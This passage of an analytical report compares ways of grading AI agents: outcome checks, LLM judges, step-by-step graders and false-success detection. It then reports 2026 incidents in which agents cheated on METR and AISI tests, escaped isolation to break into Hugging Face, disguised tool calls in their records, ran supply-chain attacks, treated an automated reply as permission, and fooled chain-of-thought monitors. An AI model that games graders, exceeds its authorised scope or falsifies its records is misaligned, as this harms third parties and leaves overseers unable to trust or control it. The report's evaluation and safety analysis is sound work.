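| What the extra checks cover | Compliance with the rules, true statements, promises kept, the customer's wishes and questions | Tool calls, arguments, order, final records and prohibited actions |
| Who applies the extra checks | GPT-5 | A program |
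| Example | GPT-5, retail: 79% falls to 58% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 94.4% falls to 83.6% |

The first gap consists of runs that reached the right final state but broke a rule. The second consists largely of runs in which the agent gave an acceptable reply without doing the work correctly. A false departure time could pass CRM-Agent-Bench, since a task's list of checks may not cover it and the LLM judge can't see the flight data. Some runs in the second gap may have used a valid method that didn't match the required tool calls.

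The two headline figures also have different denominators. The 27% for GPT-5 is a share of its successful runs, while the 10.5 to 11.0 points are a share of all tasks. GPT-5's retail drop is 21 points, and Gemini's drop is about 11% of its apparent successes. Even with a common denominator, the figures come from different models and tasks.

The closest equivalent to a corrupt success in CRM-Agent-Bench is a run that completes the task but breaks a prohibition. The sixteen systems made 2,640 runs on the 165 tasks with at least one prohibition. They passed every check in 1,764 runs and broke a prohibition in 232. If all 232 had met every other requirement, they would make up 12% of otherwise successful runs. The true share is probably lower, because some of them will also have failed for other reasons. This 12% ceiling is close to GPT-5's 11% rate of policy compliance violations among its airline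 successes, and well below its overall corruption rate of 27%.

In most of the failed runs on these tasks (644), the agent respected the prohibitions but did not meet some other requirement. Nemotron Super 3 120B avoided prohibited actions most often, at 95.2%, but came fourteenth in overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, and an agent that attempts less has fewer chances to do something forbidden. Measuring violations only among successful runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because in some τ-bench tasks the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does very little can still pass.

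## Tests of the graders: planted errors and valid alternative routes

The audit of τ-bench successes used an LLM judge but did not measure how many violations the judge missed. Evaluators can measure this by planting known errors in sound runs and checking how many the grader detects. A grader can also wrongly reject a run that solved the task in a way the designers didn't expect.

### Planted flaws and the evidence bank

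*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, a grader that needs no reference path. An LLM judge assesses the run using an "evidence bank", a running list of each tool call, its arguments and its result. TRACE then scores the run for efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity.

To score efficiency, the judge waits until the agent has given a correct answer and picks out the smallest set of evidence that supports it:

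efficiency = pieces of evidence needed / pieces of evidence collected

Suppose a customer asks when her flight lands. The agent retrieves her reservation, looks up the flight, reads the baggage rules and looks up the same flight again. It needs only two of the four results to answer, so its efficiency is 0.5.

The hallucination score is the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning goes beyond the evidence collected so far. A fact the model remembers from training counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Adaptivity is scored only after a tool fails. The agent scores 1 if it acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, and 0 if it repeats the same call or gets stuck.

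TRACE's adaptivity score rewards one kind of good detour, but its efficiency score can penalise another. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 already had the café name it needed but made another tool call as a precaution, which TRACE counted as waste. A roundabout route can still score 1 for efficiency if the answer depends on everything the agent collected, because TRACE doesn't check for shorter routes.

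Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on tasks from GTA, a tool-use benchmark that includes questions about images. They had GPT-4o reorder the steps of correct solutions where the dependencies allowed it, then insert flaws such as an unnecessary call or an unsupported assumption. The resulting set has 761 runs. The table shows how often each judge labelled a step correctly, with and without the evidence bank.

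| Judge model | Efficiency, plain judge | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain judge | Hallucination, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |

The evidence bank helped most with efficiency, but on a second dataset of tool-call lists without reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on efficiency rose by only 1.8 percentage points and Claude's fell slightly. Accuracy per step is also a lenient measure, because a judge that approves every step of a five-step run with one planted flaw is 80% accurate.

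Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, especially in this set, because the researchers kept a run only if three language models, including GPT-4o itself, all accepted it as a valid example. That filter would probably have removed any flaw too subtle for those models to recognise.

TRACE did well on valid reorderings. When runs were correct and efficient but made their calls in different orders, GPT-4.1 gave them an average efficiency score of 96.9 out of 100 under TRACE, compared with 84.0 under an earlier method called PIPA. These runs all used the same calls, so the test doesn't show how TRACE scores a solution that uses different tools.

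When Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to real agents, limited to ten turns per task, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had an accuracy of 52% or 53%. Their adaptivity differed much more, averaging 63% for o3-mini and 81% for GPT-4.1, and all four judges scored GPT-4.1 higher. The paper's claim that Qwen-72B is more efficient than GPT-4.1 has weaker support, since two of the four judges rated GPT-4.1 as more efficient. High scores can also reflect inactivity. Mistral-7B almost never hallucinated because it tended to give up, and its accuracy was under 2%.

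### Judges that flag sound runs

A judge can catch many planted errors by objecting to most runs. *trajectory-judge* measures this by comparing each faulty run with the sound run it came from. A script plays the agent at a simulated support desk and handles each refund request in six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund or escalate, and reply. A program then changes one thing and replays the run. The test includes 50 runs with each of six kinds of fault, plus 100 sound runs.

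Four of the six faults don't change the reply. For example, when the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, the customer gets the same message as if it had checked. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect these faults. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged sound runs just as often, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds.

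The paper therefore recommends reporting a difference, which it calls paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged

For the four faults that don't affect the reply, the difference is zero. Across all six kinds of fault, the judge flagged 61% of faulty runs, but its paired discrimination was only 0.16. If 5% of a company's runs were faulty, about one in eleven of this judge's flags would be correct.

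The same model did much better when it saw every step and was instructed to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 sound runs. The instructions mattered as well as the extra information, since paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1 when the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

The step-by-step judge was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. One kind of fault adds a false statement to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was useless under the same instructions because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

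The judges' perfect record on sound runs comes from a narrow test, because all 100 runs follow the same script. To test the judges on less predictable runs, the study had a model act as the agent in 60 conversations. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. The planted stops ended with a holding message, while the seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

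The judge that read only the request and reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker. The step-by-step judge flagged 4 of those 47, and all 4 had repeated a call. These results don't establish which judge is better on natural errors, because there were only 13 faulty runs and the same model acted as agent and judge. They suggest, however, that results on planted errors can be too optimistic.

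The study also tested a strict rule that the agent must make its calls in the same sequence as the script. On the scripted runs, the rule caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, with no false alarms. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that had passed the checker, so it would have sent more than half of them for review. In some of the flagged runs, the agent may really have skipped the policy, which the checker's other rules can't detect.

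### Confident closing messages

Misleading endings are common outside this small test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but fails the benchmark's check of the final state. A corrupt success, by contrast, passes that check. Benchmarks catch false successes automatically, but a company serving real customers usually has no reference database to compare with.

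The study covers 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim success or admit failure and labelled 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The telecom customer can check whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims, but Advani notes that the three domains also differ in other ways.

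Five LLM judges then tried to distinguish false successes from real ones, using five different sets of instructions. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 on AUROC, the measure used earlier for AgentLens, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving it the benchmark's specification of the task didn't help. The other judges included older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current models may do better.

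Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 closer to complete than runs that admitted failure. Some of that difference may be deserved, since agents that report success often have succeeded. In a more direct test, removing the closing message improved four of the five judges' own scores, but Sonnet's rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The closing message therefore explains part of the problem, but the judges still had trouble with the rest of the run.

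A simple classifier based on which words appear in the run did better than the judges. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier had learned from labelled examples and the judges hadn't, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a practical method than for deciding which is better at interpreting a run.

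The paper's most striking comparison is misleading. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that each grader rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most about 22% of them. The AUROC figures don't depend on this proportion, so they are a fairer guide.

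Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps and record their own status as "success" or "fail". Agents claimed success in 76% of the failed runs with a recorded status. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weak evidence against them because the test compared false claims of success with failures that the agent admitted. The task was incomplete in both groups, so a judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

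### Checks without a language model

Rule-based graders avoid these problems by checking the record of tool calls instead of judging how convincing it sounds. They don't have to require a particular route. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's calls in order and check whether each one is possible at that point. The tool must exist, the arguments must have the right form, and any record the call refers to must be available. A run gets full marks if every call passes, whichever route it took.

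The partial score is the fraction of a run's calls that come before the first invalid one. If a run makes five calls and the fourth is the first invalid one, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers also record whether the agent went on to complete the task.

They compared several ways of running an agent on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The table shows three of them with GPT-5.4.

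| Method | Tasks completed | Every call valid | Completed after an invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 61% | 69% | 0 of 61 runs |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 94% | 47% | 93 of 106 runs |
| Follows a plan checked in advance | 94% | 94% | 0 of 12 runs |

The two methods with plans completed the same number of tasks, but about half of the successes with an unchecked plan included an invalid call. How much this matters depends on the call. If an agent tries to delete a contact without the required identifier, the software rejects the call, and the agent can look up the identifier and try again without harm. The score still counts the first attempt as a failure of the path.

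An agent can also fail a task while making only valid calls, for example by booking the wrong flight. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 with ReAct made no invalid calls in 95% of runs, but no method completed more than 51% of the tasks with that model. Checking the plan in advance did not consistently help on these tasks. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date as the conversation develops.

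*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks whether an agent used the right evidence. For each question, a "contract" specifies where the agent must look, which records it may use and the latest date they may come from. The agent can search in any order. Some questions ask whether something happened, and an agent that answers "no" must have checked the places where a record would be. Others ask what an employee could have known on a given date, or whether one event caused another.

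The final score combines marks for the answer and the trajectory, then reduces them according to the rate of access violations, v:

score = (answer weight × answer + trajectory weight × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

In one case, the agent had to say whether an employee had created a page in the company's documentation. It said no, without opening the page that would have proved it wrong. The answer scored 0 and the trajectory 0.273. With a trajectory weight of 0.7 and no violations, the final score was 0.191. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

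The judges saw only the question and the agent's written response, so they had the same limitation as the reply-only judge at the support desk. The answer was also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it. GroundEval's main purpose is to catch correct answers based on evidence the agent shouldn't have used, but the answers in all three of the paper's worked cases are wrong. The full test ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about an invented company. On two of the three types of question, the model's answers scored higher when it had no access to documents, which raises doubts about the questions or how the program scored the answers.

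Contracts can also be too strict. In another case, the agent argued that an HR employee could have known about a design discussion because she had attended a meeting with the people involved. GroundEval marked this wrong because her role had no access to meeting transcripts. The agent's evidence was weak, since the meeting it cited was about something else. But people do learn things in meetings, and a contract that equates knowledge with access to files doesn't account for this.

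| Grader | What counts as an error | Treatment of other valid routes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Unneeded evidence, unsupported reasoning, no change of approach after a tool fails | Accepts most reorderings | A roundabout route in which every step contributes |
| Step-by-step judge in *trajectory-judge* | A departure from the written procedure | Flagged 4 of 47 varied runs that passed the checker | False statements in the reply |
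| Prefix Executability | A call that is impossible at that point | Accepts any sequence of valid calls | A valid call that does the wrong thing |
| GroundEval | Forbidden evidence or a missing search | Accepts any route within the contract | Anything the contract leaves out |

### A valid route marked wrong

The best-known example of a grader rejecting a reasonable solution is the τ²-bench run mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the ban on changing basic economy flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a distressed customer who wants to move the booking by two days; the benchmark's expected response is a refusal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* relays Anthropic's account and gives the same expected response.

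Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer to a higher cabin and then changing the flights. In its published reasoning, it quoted the rule that lets any passenger change cabin and acknowledged that the plan would cost the customer more.

There is a good case that the solution respects the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. Basic economy tickets are cheaper because they are less flexible, and a customer who upgrades pays for more flexibility. But the airline might still want such customers to buy a new ticket, and the benchmark's designers evidently expected a refusal. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but adds that finding a way around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic was promoting its own model, and we can't tell from a single case how often graders make this mistake.

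The grader checked only the outcome, and it rejected this run because the upgrade left the booking in a different state from the one the designers expected. This method therefore did not keep the agent from being penalized for an unexpected route. A checker that tested each step against the policy would have passed the run.

The case also affects the study of false success. Advani's data include runs by Opus 4.5, and the labels depend on the benchmark's verdict and the agent's closing message. If an agent upgraded a customer, changed her flights and truthfully reported that it had done so, the method could label the run a false success. An LLM judge that correctly called the run a success would then be marked wrong.

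### Grading outcomes or steps

Companies that build agents tend to recommend grading outcomes. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, like the Anthropic guidance described earlier, advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls on complex tasks, because a model "may take an unexpected but entirely correct path".

This argument becomes stronger as agents improve, because more capable agents are likely to find more of the good routes that designers missed. The merged references used to score coding runs allowed several routes but still missed some good ones. False alarms are also a bigger problem when most runs are sound. The step-by-step judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged none of 100 sound runs, but that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

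Supporters of trajectory grading can reply that an outcome check also depends on what the designers anticipated, as the airline case shows. Their main argument is that an agent can skip a step and still produce correct final records, a limitation Yao and colleagues conceded for τ-bench. If a company requires an eligibility check before every refund, an agent that skips the check is a problem even if every customer so far happened to qualify.

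An advocate of outcome grading could suggest making the important step part of the outcome, for example by having the software record each eligibility check and refuse a refund without one. This works well where the company controls the software, though a program can't easily record whether the agent described a policy honestly. The advocate could also argue that repeated runs will expose lucky successes without anyone having to read the steps. Repeated runs are less help with broken rules, because an agent can skip the same check every time and still get the right result.

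The two sides are closer than this suggests. Google suggests using an LLM judge to assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", so even its outcome-based check involves looking at the steps. Prefix Executability and GroundEval both grade steps without requiring a particular order. The two sides still disagree about which steps deserve their own check. A reasonable test is whether the person responsible for the work would object to a step, or to its absence, even if the result was right.

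| Task | What to grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software that has thorough tests | The final code | Many routes are sound, and the tests can check the result |
| Changing a booking or paying a refund | The final records, required confirmations and forbidden actions | Correct records can hide an unauthorised step |
| Reporting that a document doesn't exist | The answer and where the agent searched | An agent that didn't look can guess correctly |
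| Answering questions from confidential files | The answer and every file the agent opened | Opening the wrong file may itself do harm |
| Finding out why an agent fails | The individual steps | The outcome doesn't show where the run went wrong |

For tasks such as bookings and refunds, evaluators can use programs to check the records and detect forbidden actions, and use LLM judges only for what the agent told the customer. The judge needs a specific instruction to compare each statement with the tools' output, since the support-desk judge read every step and still accepted most of the invented promises. Its test set should also include valid runs that take unusual routes, because otherwise a grader that rejects every unfamiliar solution could get a perfect score.

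## Runs that reached the goal by forbidden means

Corrupt successes in customer service usually involved a false statement or a skipped step. In several programming and hacking tests in 2026, agents went further and attacked the test or computers outside it. Such runs can produce results that look correct, so evaluators have to decide whether reaching the goal by forbidden means counts as success.

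### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

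To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

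In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. On one task, the model's interim submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how it scores these runs.

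| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much partly because the two higher ones exceed the length of the longest tasks. If a model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks, a curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 49 hours. If it succeeds on 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 189 hours. Reclassifying a few runs on the longest tasks can therefore increase the estimated horizon severalfold.

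Each scoring rule also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as asked, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a solution it may have copied. Excluding the runs makes the model look better than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

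METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat less in another harness.

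### Attempted cheating in hacking tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on cheating in AISI's own hacking tests. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that the agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. The tests require hacking, so the rules concern which systems the agent may attack. Common violations included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

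Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI manually reviews transcripts before it publishes capability scores, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

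AISI used an LLM judge to find the attempts by reading each run's full trajectory. AISI tested the judge on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed, and treats the published rates as lower bounds. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability.

Reading the agents' actions revealed cheating more reliably than asking them about it. When AISI questioned models afterwards, the models often didn't acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes while it works) often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

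One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The agent tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. An agent given an impossible task can only fail, stop and report the problem, or "succeed" by forbidden means, so a high score on such a task is evidence of cheating.

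### The break-in at Hugging Face

Impossible tasks also played a large part in the most serious incident of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Many got around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

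According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An internal research model drove most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

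#### Why the agents attacked

METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to get the answers. Many already had a way to produce the correct flag without exploiting the program, but they kept going. They had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the grader would also check how they obtained the flag.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also says that concern about the grader kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

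METR's reading relies heavily on the agents' chains of thought, which may not reveal why an agent acted. Anthropic learned this from incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. It first suggested that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. The evidence for METR's reading is stronger because the agents' actions also support it: they continued when an agent pursuing only the flag would have had no reason to.

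#### Tampering with the record

The agents expected their methods to be checked, which gave them a reason to falsify their own trajectories. METR and Redwood Research report that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale.

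Falsified records are a problem for every method of trajectory grading. A grader that checks each tool call against the rules will pass a run in which the recorded calls are not the ones the agent made. Evaluators can reduce the risk by recording actions on a system the agent can't reach. The agents rarely tried to alter their chains of thought, although a grader with access to the full transcript could have read those.

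The agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join were not 700 independent tests in which an agent broke the rules. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part, while a few recognised it as wrong and refused. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

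### Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested whether OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would attack targets outside its task, and published the results on 28 September 2026. It ran the tests before the model's release and in a simulation, so they affected no real systems. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

A supply-chain attack is tampering with software that other people will later install. AISI found that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some of the difference may reflect ability, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail. But Astra also did various other unsanctioned things more often than the earlier models, including creating fake identities to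 deceive software developers.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of the attacks, but not all. When AISI rewrote the task to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

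OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model leaves its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0.0% of the time.

Both results can be right, because a score of zero on one test does not guarantee good behaviour on another. OpenAI had stepped up training against the behaviours that contributed to the incident, so Astra may have learned to be careful in situations like the one in OpenAI's test, but less so elsewhere. Astra may also have detected that AISI's test was a simulation and behaved differently than it would in a real setting. AISI names this possibility as the test's main limitation.

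### How the developers responded

As part of its response, OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as the result, and that reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This directly addresses the impossible tasks, because if an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting that a task can't be done, training can teach it to keep trying until something works.

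OpenAI also extended its monitoring. A monitor that looks at single actions can miss an attack made of ordinary steps, such as saving a file, installing a package and opening a web page, so monitors need to examine the whole sequence. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools. If on-call staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

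OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour. Another weakness was that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the significance of what an internal team had seen in late May, when an agent was using a message board.

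Anthropic also ran new monitors on its own incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought would have missed this, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. The LLM judges that gave too much credit to confident closing messages made a similar mistake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

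In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for later models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests.

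#### An unplanned route in December

On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. This case is harder to classify because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

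The models used a flaw that the designers hadn't intended, which could count as cheating under METR's definition. But finding unintended flaws is also the task in a hacking test, and this flaw was in the network the models were supposed to attack. AISI counted the runs as solved and disclosed the error. That seems reasonable, as long as readers treat the result as success on an easier task than the one AISI designed.

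### How often it happens in ordinary use

The incidents show that capable agents sometimes pursue a goal by means they have no permission to use, and that this can do real damage. We can't tell from them how often this happens in ordinary use, and even the published rates for a single model vary widely.

| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with attempted cheating | 12.6% |
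| AISI, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaving the assigned scope | 48.2% |
| OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Leaving the assigned scope | 0.0% |
| Anthropic, re-creation of its incident | Claude Mythos 5 | A severely harmful action | About 80% |
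| Anthropic, re-creation of its incident | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | A severely harmful action | About 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate ranges from 6.3% to 48.2%, depending on the task and how a violation is defined. Evaluators designed several of these tests to provoke violations. Most also ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold on ExploitGym tasks.

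Unclear permissions can also raise the rate. In another AISI evaluation, on 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed which systems the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet, and that AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

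These are reasons to expect lower rates in ordinary use, and Anthropic believes the misbehaviour in its incidents is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. But milder forms occur in other kinds of work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. A user's task, like a benchmark task, can also be impossible by accident, and an ordinary user is less likely to read the transcript.

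The largest search so far is Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often such incidents occur in ordinary use, because the transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, and many of the agents had no internet access to misuse. A model reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged for signs of internet access, so the scan could have missed other kinds of violations.

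A single good outcome is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic resumed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

To estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real work and a grader with a known rate of missed violations. Outsiders would also need far more access than they usually get. METR has asked for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder. The sample would have to be very large. If one run in 100,000 led to a serious breach, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of finding none, while a company handling a million runs a day would have about ten breaches in that time.
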